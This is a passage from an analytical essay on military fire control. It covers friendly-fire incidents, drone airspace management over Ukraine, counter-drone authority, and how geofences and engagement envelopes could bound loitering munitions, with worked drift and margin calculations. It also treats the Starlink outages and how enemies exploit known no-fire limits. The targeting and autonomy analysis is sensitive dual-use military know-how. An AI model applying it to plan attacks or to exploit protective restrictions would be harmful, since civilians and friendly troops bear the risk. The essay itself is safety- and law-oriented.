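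People also caught errors that the machines had missed. The best-documented example is the legal officer watching the Gettysburg's shots, although he was too late. The evidence is thinner for another case, which comes from a television station's account relayed in a 2004 article from The Register, now copied in the AI Incident Database. A Patriot unit's screens reportedly showed friendly aircraft as missiles, and a technician ran in and told the crew not to shoot.

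Crews may have corrected the software many more times than the public record shows, because boards of inquiry meet after a shootdown and rarely after a crew decides not to fire. Suppose Patriot's computers had mislabelled 20 friendly aircraft in 2003 and the crews had rejected 18 of the labels. The public record would show two human errors and none of the 18 corrections. Nobody has published the real number of corrections. Boards also rarely examine cases in which software stopped a crew from making a mistake, so the official cases cannot show whether people or machines judge more reliably.

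Machines can also apply a limit precisely but in the wrong place. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery there had been running for more than 100 hours, and its clock calculations had drifted by about a third of a second. As a result, the battery searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky and never fired. Users had already noticed the drift, and engineers had written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

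The cases are a good argument for letting either the person or the machine stop a shot, so that firing needs both to agree. This would have prevented the bombing near Kandahar if the computer had held the controller's position, and perhaps the loss of the Tornado if the Patriot crew had been trained to doubt the screen. But each check will sometimes stop a shot at a real enemy. If the person and the machine independently each refused 5 per cent of genuine missiles by mistake, nearly 10 per cent would get through without being fired at. That would be about one of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003.

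## Airspace crowded with drones

The aircraft in those shootdowns carried crews, flew from known bases and appeared on radar, whereas a small drone can take off from a field and be back on the ground in 20 minutes. According to a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, published on DVIDS in September 2025, each combat brigade is expected to fly hundreds of small drones soon. These drones will share low airspace with helicopters, shells and each other, under rules that armies wrote for far fewer aircraft.

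### The inherited tools

A ground commander holds the ground in his area but not the air above it. The airspace control authority, normally the joint force's air commander, controls the air and may hand part of it to an army headquarters that can manage it. His staff divide the air with a few standard measures:

- A restricted operations zone reserves a block of airspace for one activity, such as a drone mission, and limits who else may enter.
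- A corridor is a route with fixed edges and heights.
- A coordinating altitude is the height at which responsibility passes from one control agency to another, often from air force controllers above to an army division below.
- A coordination level is the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly.

The staff publish these measures in the airspace control order. The order usually covers 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, an advisory dated 2023 that nonetheless quotes a July 2025 memorandum. The handbook gives a planning cycle of 72 or 96 hours. Even updates every two hours, as in past large operations, are too slow for most small drones.

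A drone crew's request goes through its company and battalion to the brigade's airspace cell, and sometimes on to the division. For long-range drones, the handbook recommends at least 30 minutes' notice. That suits a flight of several hours, but it is longer than a 20-minute flight. If a brigade flew 400 missions a day and one officer spent four minutes on each request, a day's requests would take nearly 27 hours.

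The handbook therefore exempts most small drones from individual requests. In its sample plan, each battalion has a standing restricted operations zone, open around the clock, that runs from 3 kilometres behind the leading troops to 3 kilometres beyond the objective, with a ceiling of 300 feet (90 metres). Crews may fly there under their unit's own rules, but must "go to ground" as soon as they see a helicopter.

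The Air Force advisory argues that existing doctrine is a sound basis for controlling drones but leaves basic questions open, such as whether a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target) counts as an aircraft or as fires. The answer determines whether the airspace staff or the fire support staff has to clear it.

### Traffic and losses over Ukraine

National totals allow a rough estimate of drone traffic over one stretch of front. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) also reports Kyiv's claim that its drones had struck more than a million Russian targets since January. By September, that averaged roughly 4,000 a day. According to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi puts the success rate of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an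 onboard camera, at 20 to 40 per cent on both sides.

Ukraine launches 10,000 to 20,000 attack drones a day, if his figure, from early 2025 at the latest, still holds. Spread evenly along some 1,200 kilometres of front, that is 40 to 80 flights a day over every 5 kilometres. The estimate is loose because both figures come from the Ukrainian military and a bomber drone can hit several targets in one flight.

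If each flight lasts 20 minutes, an average 5-kilometre stretch would have only about one Ukrainian attack drone in the air at a time. But crews concentrate where an assault is under way, and they share the air with reconnaissance drones, Russian drones and interceptors. Better air defence adds to the crowding because interceptors are themselves drones. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, quotes a Ukrainian air force colonel as saying that they now account for about a third of the Russian drones Ukraine destroys.

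The best recent figure for drones lost to friendly fire comes from Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, who said that Russian troops shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"* (2026). He attributed nearly one in four losses to technical faults and one in five to broken fibre-optic cables or dead batteries. He was citing intercepted Russian conversations, and as a Ukrainian spokesman he is not a neutral source.

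Russian soldiers also have a reason to hide such mistakes. United24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* describes fire groups that shoot down friendly drones because nobody told them the flight paths, then present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. United24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, though it credits this account to The Moscow Times.

Jamming was once the larger problem. Ukrainian News Agency's *Every second Russian drone falls due to action of friendly EW systems* reports a Forbes estimate, apparently from 2024, that friendly jamming caused half of Russian drone losses. Voloshyn's list gives no share for jamming. One likely reason is that many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect.

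The evidence that Ukrainian forces bring down their own drones is testimony. In Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, a Ukrainian describes infantry who cannot tell whose drone is overhead and jam every frequency "because they're scared". In 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, says interceptor crews sometimes hit friendly drones because they have so little time to identify them. He adds that other pilots hold back for fear of destroying an expensive friendly aircraft.

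Ukraine manages its crowded airspace with a notification system called Mission Control, part of the Delta map. Each crew enters its drone's type, route and mission, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 150,000 digital reports*. Commanders can allocate zones and coordinate flights with neighbouring units, jammers and air defence. The module also manages frequencies, so drones in one area queue for take-off, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian UAV units are actively mastering the Mission Control module*. This limits traffic by radio channel, because two pilots on the same channel can disable each other's drones without a collision.

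When the ministry opened the Mission Control module to all Delta users, it handled 900 missions a day, a small part of the likely traffic. By March 2026 every corps was using it, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. That means some crews in every corps file their flights, but not that every crew files every flight.

### Ways to share low airspace

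Fixed height layers need no radio link. In the handbook's example, the smallest drones stay around treetop height, short-range drones below 300 feet, medium-range drones below 1,000 feet (300 metres) and long-range drones between 2,000 and 4,000 feet (600 to 1,200 metres). But layers don't separate drones of the same type, and attack drones and interceptors have to cross them to dive or climb. Many small drones also measure height from their take-off point. If a crew holds 90 metres on its display while the drone crosses into a valley 60 metres deep, the drone will be 150 metres above the ground.

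Short time slots let drones use a small cell of airspace one at a time. A drone flying at 15 metres a second crosses a one-kilometre cell in just over a minute. Two-minute slots, which leave a margin for late arrivals, allow 30 crossings an hour. A drone that has to watch a village for 20 minutes uses ten slots, and the enemy may move before the next slot opens.

*3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* (Laga, 2026) describes a coarser version used by a US Army aviation task force in Europe. Under green status, small drones may fly up to 500 feet (150 metres) because no helicopters are due. Under amber, they must keep clear of planned helicopter corridors. Red grounds them all, and the task force reserves it for emergencies and sudden changes of mission. The colours are meant for drone operators who were infantrymen rather than pilots, and the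 plan relies on agreed rules because they still work under jamming.

Jamming can still stop a change to red from arriving, so green, like an open kill box, should expire at a set time unless somebody renews it.

Self-separation would let drones detect one another and steer apart. The Air Force advisory notes that small drones lack equipment to see and avoid other aircraft, and that their weak emissions make them hard to detect. Broadcasting a drone's position would help nearby aircraft avoid it, but would also make it easier for the enemy to find.

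Collisions between small drones should also be rare. If 60 of them, each half a metre wide, flew at random in the lowest 100 metres over 25 square kilometres, they would collide about once a day, or about once every two or three hours if they bunched into a tenth of that space. Those collisions may be tolerable when the drones are cheap, but a single drone hitting a helicopter can bring down the aircraft and its crew.

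Electronic friend-or-foe tags, which work like an aircraft's transponder, could help keep soldiers from shooting down their own side's drones. But the soldier under the drone needs a device to send the coded challenge, and someone has to load the current code into thousands of drones that may each fly only once. If tags worked 98 per cent of the time, 20 of every 1,000 friendly flights would still go unidentified. An enemy who recovers a drone intact may also recover its code.

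Live control wastes the least airspace, but it needs a shared picture of where every drone is. Modern War Institute describes Delta's layers as including friendly drone activity, but warns that a first report is rarely complete. Front-line crews may be unable to send updates. Russia now also fits some of its long-range attack drones with jamming equipment to disrupt Ukrainian interceptors, according to United24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses*. Units need fixed layers and expiring permissions to fall back on when the shared picture stops updating.

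### Sixty drones and one battery

Suppose 60 small drones are flying below 300 metres, evenly spread over a cell 5 kilometres on each side. The captain's howitzers are spread across 400 metres in the middle of the southern edge and fire north at a target 13.7 kilometres away.

If she closes the whole cell for each mission, a drone at the centre has to fly 2.5 kilometres to leave it. At 15 metres a second, that takes nearly three minutes, and the enemy may be gone by then. Emptying the cell, firing and letting the drones return takes about ten minutes. Twenty missions a day would keep the drones out for 200 minutes, a loss of 200 drone-hours, and six missions an hour would keep the cell closed continuously.

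Closing only the shells' path takes much less space. On the low trajectory used earlier, which peaks at 1,200 metres, a shell climbs past 300 metres, and so above every drone, about 920 metres from the gun. It comes back down outside the cell. With a margin of 100 metres on each side of the guns, the captain has to close a strip 600 metres wide and a kilometre long, or 2.4 per cent of the cell. One or two drones would be inside it, and each could leave in 20 seconds.

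She could also leave all the airspace open. Assuming each shell sweeps a tube with a cross-section of one square metre through the drones' airspace, its chance of hitting a drone is about one in 125,000. If she fires 360 shells a day, she will hit roughly one drone a year.

| | Close the whole cell | Close the shells' path | Close nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area closed | 25 km² | 0.6 km² | None |
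| Drones that must move | 60 | 1 or 2 | None |
| Longest wait for the guns | Nearly 3 minutes | 20 seconds | None |
| Drone-hours lost in 20 missions | 200 | 5 | None |
| Drones hit by shells in a year | None | None | About 1 |

To close the path, the captain has to know which one or two of the 60 crews to call. Without a live picture of the airspace, she has to warn all of them. She could instead keep a permanent no-fly wedge in front of the guns, but she would have to move it whenever the battery moved.

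For cheap drones, the best choice is to close no airspace, which the handbook allows. Commanders decide which drones need not keep clear of shell paths, weighing occasional collisions against slower fires. The calculation changes if the target is inside the cell, because fragments may hit the drone watching it. It also changes if helicopters are present, and fire software should still check the flight path for them.

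### Who may fire at an unknown drone

The smallest units usually hold the authority to engage drones, so the decision may fall to a soldier who has a shotgun but no screen showing which drones are friendly. The US Army's criteria for judging a drone hostile don't help him much, because they include watching friendly troops, which his platoon's own drone does all day. Before a headquarters puts its troops under weapons free against drones, it should be able to tell them when friendly drones are due overhead.

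The Air Force advisory describes how a base commander receives authority, through the airspace control order, to shoot down drones within a set zone around the air base. It calls for the area air defence commander to be prepared to stop attacks on friendly drones. It also lists as an open question who has the authority to prevent fratricide when crewed aircraft, drones, loitering munitions and shells conflict.

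Inside the United States, Section 130i of Title 10 lets the military act against drones that threaten its installations and missions, but gives it no general power to police the airspace. The military must also notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of any counter-drone action there.

Two laser incidents occurred near the Mexican border in February 2026, and one destroyed a US government drone. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser lent by the Army, and the FAA abruptly closed the airspace at El Paso. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) cites reports that the target was a party balloon, while the Associated Press says nothing was hit.

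About two weeks later, the US military used the same type of laser on a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, US officials confirmed to The War Zone. The War Zone dates the shot to Wednesday 25 February, but the Associated Press, in CFJC Today's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), says it happened on Thursday. In a joint statement, the agencies said only that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

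The agencies had not yet explained why the crew didn't know whose drone it was. No battle was under way, so a shared schedule of government flights or a phone call might have prevented the shot. The FAA instead expanded its flight restrictions in the area until 24 June. These restrictions keep other pilots away but would not stop two agencies with permission to be there from repeating the mistake.

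### Approvals in autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to units faster. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon said the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. Under the memorandum, legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once officials have the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed, and officials may grant interim approvals where tests show low or manageable risk. The memorandum also calls for faster approval of radio frequencies, which matters because a jammer can disable friendly equipment.

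A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed the route for legal paperwork but kept the instruction to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The memorandum does not give anyone new authority to shoot at an unknown drone. The same task force had come closer to doing so in January 2026, when it widened the authority of commanders at US installations to detect, assess and respond to drones.

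Even so, the autumn memorandum may affect how often troops fire. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, so refusing now takes more work. The memorandum also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But more units will be able to repeat the Fort Hancock mistake, and faster approvals do not help them identify friendly drones.

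## Turning a control measure into a geofence or engagement envelope

A fire support officer looking at a kill box knows its boundaries, which headquarters opened it, which weapons it is for and whether there is a clinic inside, even if his screen shows only the boundaries. For a weapon that attacks without radio contact, somebody has to write all of this down before launch. The result is an engagement envelope, the full set of limits within which the weapon may attack without a new human decision.

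A 2012 US Department of Defense directive required autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within the time the commander intended, but it did not mention area. The 2023 revision added an explicit geographic limit (Scharre, CNAS, 2023).

### Three fences

A loitering munition needs separate geofences for where it may fly, where it may select a target, and where its effects may fall.

Suppose the captain's brigade launches a loitering munition to hunt rocket launchers in a 9-kilometre square that the corps has opened, about the size of a keypad at the equator. On the way, it passes over the brigade's own infantry. If a single fence encloses both the route and the square, the munition may attack a friendly truck that its software mistakes for a launcher. If the fence encloses only the square, the munition is outside its limits at takeoff. The area where it may fly therefore has to be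 larger than the area where it may select targets.

The effects area differs from both the area where targets are permitted and the area where the munition may fly. A launcher 40 metres inside the edge of the square is a permitted target, but a warhead with a 100-metre effects radius would reach 60 metres beyond the edge. The launcher may also drive off during the attack and draw the munition across the edge. The effects area must exclude the clinic, though the munition may fly over it.

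*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes a plan for a defensive drone swarm that would have one zone to fly in and a secondary zone to scan and attack in. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) adds limits on effects to limits on target type, time and space.

A munition can also fail in flight and fall with its warhead still on board, so routing it over a town endangers the town even if the munition is not allowed to attack there.

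### The fields a measure needs

| Field | What a map overlay usually shows | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | An outline | Corner coordinates in order, the coordinate system, and which fence the shape belongs to |
| Height | Sometimes a floor and a ceiling | Both figures, and whether they count from sea level or from the ground |
| Start and expiry | Effective times, sometimes only a start | Both times in one time zone, and whether expiry applies to release or impact |
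| Owner | The headquarters' name | A code that proves who issued the measure, and who may change it |
| Target class | Nothing | Classes the weapon can recognise, and how sure it must be |
| Weapon | Implied by the type of measure | A list of permitted weapons |
| Number of engagements | Nothing | A limit for each weapon |
| Version | At best, the date of the overlay | A number that rises with every change |
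| Rule for conflicts | Nothing | Which measure takes priority where two overlap |

A trained officer fills gaps in a control measure by consulting doctrine and the operation order, or by asking. Software can do this only if its designers provide for it. Errors can also enter through the shape itself. If a clerk enters the corners of a square in the wrong order, the outline crosses itself like a bow tie and covers only half the ground. This would prevent engagement in half of a kill box or leave half of a no-fire area unprotected. Anyone who displays the stored shape on a map before launch will see the error at once.

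A limit on the number of engagements is hard to enforce across a group of munitions. If the corps permits four strikes and the brigade launches 12 munitions with no link between them, none can register the others' strikes. Each munition can strike only once because the attack destroys it, so a limit of four stored in every munition still allows 12 strikes. The brigade can guarantee the limit only by arming no more than four munitions.

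Overlapping permissions cause a subtler error. Suppose one measure allows attacks on rocket launchers until 14:40 and another, over the same ground, allows attacks on any military vehicle until 14:20. At 14:30 the munition detects an army truck. Neither measure allows the attack, since the first excludes trucks and the second has expired. But a program that merges the two field by field, taking the wider target class and the later time, will produce "any military vehicle until 14:40", and the munition will attack. The software has to test each permission as a whole, then apply every restriction.

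The version number lets investigators establish which limits a munition carried. They also need the version of its recognition software, which may change for other reasons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that US Army policy requires a new legal review when soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects. Loading a new box would not normally count as a substantial change, but retraining the software to recognise tanks that the enemy has covered with tyres might. The article, written by two Army officers, calls for the Army to define substantial changes more strictly.

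### The check before an attack

At 14:22 the brigade's munition detects a launcher. The munition took off at 13:52, and jamming has blocked satellite navigation since then. It relies on inertial sensors, which work out its position by adding up its movements from a known start, so small errors accumulate. Assume that they add up to 2 kilometres an hour. The software then works through these steps:

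1. *Position estimate.* It estimates the munition's position and uses the camera's bearing and distance to place the launcher, which appears to be 1.5 kilometres inside the eastern edge of the square.
2. *Uncertainty.* After 30 minutes the estimate could be wrong by a kilometre in any direction. Blast and target movement add another 300 metres, so the launcher has to be at least 1.3 kilometres inside. It passes by 200 metres.
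3. *Clock.* The box closes at 14:40. A cheap quartz clock gains or loses a second or two a day, which hardly matters here. A clock that has restarted after a power failure matters a great deal, and the software should treat it as missing.
4. *Active rule.* It finds every measure in force at that place and time. The box permits attacks, and no restriction lies within the margin.
5. *Target class.* The recognition software labels the vehicle a rocket launcher, with more confidence than the required minimum.
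6. *Permission.* The box allows this weapon to attack this class, and the munition has an engagement left.
7. *Final check.* The dive takes 20 seconds. Just before the munition commits itself, the software repeats all the earlier steps with fresh data.

If the munition detects the same launcher in the same place at 14:34, its own position is too uncertain to permit the attack, because drift has grown to 1.4 kilometres and the required margin to 1.7 kilometres.

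The order of the steps matters less than the rule that any failed step stops the attack. A real munition would run its camera and navigation continuously, and might recognise the launcher before working out whether it was inside the square. The final check is important because a munition can circle for several minutes between finding a target and attacking it. If the software checked the permissions only at the beginning, the munition could attack after the box had closed.

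### A separate monitor

Checking position, time and number of shots takes arithmetic on a few dozen numbers. Recognising a launcher usually takes a neural network with millions of adjustable values, which engineers can test on many examples but not on every possible scene. If one program does both jobs, a fault in the recognition code may also disable the limit checks. Engineers therefore often propose a small, separate monitor that must confirm the limits are met before the warhead can arm.

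Flight control researchers call the general design run time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour against fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller. The 2022 safety study cited earlier on geofences examined a neural network controller supervised in this way.

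A monitor is simple enough for engineers to test very thoroughly, and perhaps to prove that it never permits a shot outside its stored limits. The Department of Defense also requires further testing after software changes to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. This testing is much shorter if the limits are in a separate unit that has not changed.

A monitor that takes its position from the main computer will share that computer's navigation errors, so it needs its own sensors, which add weight and expense to a munition that armies want to buy by the thousand. The monitor also can't check whether the target was identified correctly. In 2003, Patriot software labelled friendly jets as missiles, and a monitor that accepted those labels would have approved the shots.

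Limits on flight are harder to enforce than limits on firing. A monitor can prevent a shot by keeping the warhead unarmed, but a winged munition can't stop in mid-air. At 30 metres a second and a 45-degree bank, it needs about 90 metres to turn away from a geofence, so the monitor has to begin the turn that far ahead, plus a margin for navigation error.

According to Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), engineers already build limits into life-saving military drones that hold "regardless of received instructions". Such limits protect against a hasty operator or a hacked link, but they also block a commander who has a good reason to change them, such as when a platoon is taking fire from inside a no-fire area. A workable design would accept changes only through a verified message from the headquarters that owns the measure, though that message would still have to reach the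 drone.

### How much of the box is left

The following figures are illustrative. The square is 9 kilometres on a side, and navigation drifts by 2 kilometres an hour after the last good position fix. The warhead's effects reach 0.1 kilometres. The target can move at 10 metres a second during the 20 seconds between the final check and impact, which adds 0.2 kilometres. The required margin, in kilometres, is therefore:

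margin = 2 × hours since the last fix + 0.1 + 0.2

The margin comes off all four sides, so the usable part of the box is a smaller square.

| Time since last fix | Margin | Side of usable square | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.3 km | 8.4 km | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 1.3 km | 6.4 km | 51% |
| 60 minutes | 2.3 km | 4.4 km | 24% |
| 90 minutes | 3.3 km | 2.4 km | 7% |
| 126 minutes | 4.5 km | None | None |

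A narrower box shrinks to nothing sooner. At 48 degrees north, where a keypad is only 6.2 kilometres wide, about 42 per cent of it is left after half an hour and 13 per cent after an hour.

The assumed drift is roughly what a good inertial system on an airliner achieves. Cheap sensors in a small drone can build up the same error within minutes unless a camera or another aid corrects them. Manufacturers often quote a typical error, which half of all flights exceed, so the staff would have to roughly double it to cover 95 per cent of flights. With a drift of 4 kilometres an hour, the usable share is 24 per cent after half an hour, and only a patch 400 metres across remains after an hour.

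Restrictions inside the box grow for the same reason. If the clinic is at the centre with a no-fire circle of 500 metres, after half an hour the munition must treat the circle as 1.8 kilometres in radius, which cuts the usable share of the box from 51 per cent to 38. After an hour the radius is 2.8 kilometres, and less than half a square kilometre remains, split among the four corners of the usable square.

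The staff can make slightly more of the box usable by letting the munition break off later. If it can still turn away 5 seconds before impact, the target can move only 50 metres after the final check, and the usable share after an hour rises from 24 to 27 per cent. Better navigation helps much more. If the munition matches the ground below it against a stored map every ten minutes, and each match is accurate to 100 metres, at least 70 per cent of the box stays usable throughout the flight.

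The staff could also make the box bigger. To keep the full 9-kilometre square usable after an hour, they would need a box 13.6 kilometres on a side, which covers 2.3 times the area. Friendly troops would have to stay out of all of it, so poor navigation would reduce the area open to them instead of the area open to the attackers.

The Lieber Institute essay proposes treating drift as a quantity that engineers can measure and certify. A system whose position is too uncertain for a particular area would not be approved to attack on its own there. This is sound, but the certificate has to state a maximum time since the last fix, because the same munition may be accurate enough for a box 20 minutes after launch and too inaccurate for it after an hour.

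### When position, time or link is lost

A ground robot that loses contact can stop and wait, but a winged munition has to keep flying while its fuel runs out. Its designers can have it hold fire, return, destroy itself or continue under the last rule it received. The choice should depend on what the munition has lost.

Losing only the communications link is the mildest case, because the munition still has its position, clock and limits. Armies buy autonomous weapons largely for such conditions. Continuing the mission is reasonable until the permission expires, but it is dangerous if the permission has no end time or if the corps has closed the kill box early and sent in a patrol. It is also dangerous if the munition has lost its position fix, because it then applies its limits to the wrong ground.

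If the software loses its clock, it can't tell whether the kill box is still open, so the natural response is to refuse to fire. Like a kill box that lapses too early, refusing to fire does the most harm when troops depend on the weapon to stop an attack. It also doesn't determine where the munition goes next.

Returning to the launch point saves an expensive munition and keeps its warhead away from bystanders. But if the munition has lost its position fix, after an hour out and an hour back at the assumed drift it could arrive 4 kilometres off course, over friendly troops who don't expect it and may shoot at it. Enemy observers could also follow it to the launch crew.

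Self-destruction prevents the enemy from capturing the munition and leaves no live warhead for a child to find. Over a village or the brigade's own infantry, it is the worst of the four. A munition without a position fix cannot steer to a safe place first, and if it self-destructs whenever the link fails, an enemy can trigger that at a chosen moment by jamming the link.

One way to combine these responses is to assign every munition an empty disposal area and have it leave while it can still navigate there. If the area has a radius of 3 kilometres, the munition must arrive within 90 minutes of its last position fix, before drift exceeds the radius. It should disarm on the way. The staff must find such an area, which will be difficult near a crowded front, and accept that some munitions will leave with targets in view.

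Deveraux reads the Pentagon directive as requiring a system that can't reach an operator for new guidance to destroy itself or return to base. The directive's rule is to break off or get further input, which leaves that choice to designers and commanders. The Department of Defense also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A weapon that held fire whenever it was disturbed would technically meet the area limit but be of little use in a war with constant jamming.

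### Munitions that already had limits

For decades, armies have used munitions that search for targets, and some of the limits on the search came from the hardware. The US Army fired SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two small munitions on parachutes, and each munition scanned a circle about 150 metres across as it fell and fired at a vehicle if it found one. According to Deveraux, the shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. No one had to program an expiry time, because the search ended when the munition reached the ground.

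The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy developed in the 1980s, had to search a much larger area. It flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and turned on its radar when it reached the area where the ship was expected to be. A ship moving at 55 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 27.5 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, so a missile that takes that long to arrive would have to search nearly 2,400 square kilometres. The Navy never fired one at an enemy. Deveraux cites Scharre's view that commanders hesitate to spend costly missiles on uncertain targets. The Pentagon worried that LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that was never fielded, would hit the wrong target.

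According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone has searched for enemy radars since the early 1990s. Its target class is unusually easy to define because an operating radar can be detected by its transmissions, and few civilian objects transmit in the same way. Its fuel limits how long it can search.

Deveraux would set more of the limits in software. He imagines an "aerial minefield" of loitering munitions over an enemy supply road that could attack only if three or more vehicles travel together or a vehicle carries bulk fuel. Commanders could limit the hours and switch the minefield off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass. Software limits are more flexible than a parachute, but they depend on someone entering every setting correctly. A convoy of three buses would satisfy the vehicle count, so the target class has to exclude buses.

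The latest reports of drones attacking without a link do not mention geofences or engagement envelopes. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten "Terminator" drones with no communications link found and attacked Russian soldiers. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. The wreck had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side. If the second is right, nobody could have called the drone off, and any geofence stored on board either included the place where the civilians were or failed to prevent the attack.

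### Starlink and the moving front, 2022

The best-documented case of a geofence failing as a front moved involves Starlink, a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, which can switch off service by area. When Ukrainian troops advanced into Russian-held territory in autumn 2022, many of their terminals stopped working. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes a senior Ukrainian official who called some of the losses of communication "catastrophic". The worst were in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, and officials said the trouble began when troops crossed the front line. Soldiers made panicked calls to helplines.

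Engadget's *Frontline Ukraine troops are reportedly enduring Starlink outages* noted that the cause was unknown and that terminals worked in some newly liberated places. Sinicyn, a Ukrainian quoted by Euromaidan Press (2022), thought SpaceX was trying to stop Russian forces from using the service and called for closer coordination with the army. On this account, the geofence followed an old front line. Musk replied that the battlefield situation was classified. The Financial Times follow-up, *Starlink system being used in Ukraine*, reported that some terminals, mostly in the Kherson region, recovered within hours of the newspaper's earlier report.

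A later Reuters report points to something more deliberate. Three people familiar with the command told the agency that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Brovko's summary for Babel, *Reuters*, dates the order to September 2022 and says engineers turned off at least a hundred terminals. Drones and artillery lost their links, and the shutdown disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav.

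Both explanations may be true. Three people described an order, which an outdated boundary would not explain, but an order covering Kherson does not obviously explain the failures near Kharkiv, hundreds of kilometres away. The quick recovery fits either explanation, since SpaceX could have corrected a map or reversed a decision.

The result was the same for the troops. A company outside their chain of command owned the geofence, and they learned where the boundary lay by crossing it. A headquarters could have asked SpaceX to enable service in the area before an attack, but that would have told a foreign company where the attack would go. Enabling service over a much wider area would have hidden the plan, but it would also have given working service to Russian units with captured terminals.

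A communications fence can also trigger a weapon's lost-link rule. If a hundred drones that depend on the same satellite service cross the same boundary during an attack, they all lose contact within minutes. Depending on the rule, they might all turn back or all continue under orders issued before the advance.

Russian forces later suffered a similar loss. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Exploits Russian Starlink Blackout to Push Offensive, WSJ Reports* describes Ukraine regaining about 400 square kilometres after Russian units lost Starlink. One Ukrainian soldier said the loss had pushed the Russians back to "Cold War-era communications". Zelensky disputed how much of the advance the blackout explained, because the operation in the south had begun a month before it.

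## Enemies who use known restrictions

An enemy can learn any limit that a force follows consistently by watching where its shells land, even if he never sees its orders. He learns faster when the force is more disciplined. If no shell falls within 500 metres of a hospital for a month, he can set up a mortar 400 metres away and expect to survive.

### Sanctuaries in North Vietnam

From March 1965 to the end of October 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war, so his administration closed large areas to attack. *The Rules of Defeat* (Drake 1992), a US Air Force officer's thesis, lists the limits. Pilots could not strike within 30 miles (about 50 kilometres) of Hanoi or 10 miles of the port of Haiphong unless their orders named the target. Closer in, they needed White House approval.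 A buffer zone ran along the Chinese border, and for the first year or more pilots could attack a missile site only if it had fired first.

The North Vietnamese stored supplies in the closed areas and moved them through the gaps at night or in bad weather, when American fighter pilots could not identify targets. Pilots reported trucks racing back towards a sanctuary as soon as they were threatened. The North Vietnamese also put guns and war material in populated areas, which the pilots had orders to avoid. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*, they concentrated missile sites around Hanoi and Haiphong and used pauses in the bombing, such as the one from 24 December 1965 to 30 January 1966, to repair damage and send troops south.

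Drake counts 15 missile sites in 1965 and 270 by the end of 1967. The museum says that American aircraft had located 56 by the end of 1965, so Drake's first figure probably dates from earlier that year. Guns shot down more than three quarters of the aircraft lost in 1967 and 1968, but the missiles contributed, because pilots flew low to avoid them and came within range of the guns. Without any sanctuary, North Vietnam would surely still have built air defences, but more slowly and under attack. Drake, who flew in fighters and has little sympathy for the rules, concedes that they were not the only cause of the campaign's failure and that nobody can prove looser rules would have won the war.

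A no-fire area can protect enemy trucks outside its boundary. If a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a pilot needs six minutes from first sighting to strike it, a driver who watches the sky and stays within 4 kilometres of the edge can always get back in time. For that driver, a no-fire area with a 500-metre radius works like one with a 4.5-kilometre radius, at least along the roads that lead to it. A faster attack shrinks this outer ring without changing the no-fire area itself.

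### Fighting too close for artillery

Viet Cong and North Vietnamese infantry also protected themselves by staying close to American troops. In 1965 General Nguyen Chi Thanh, a communist leader in the South, ordered his units to adopt the slogan "Grab the enemy's belts to fight them", according to HistoryNet. If they got close enough, American commanders could not call in shells or bombs without hitting their own men.

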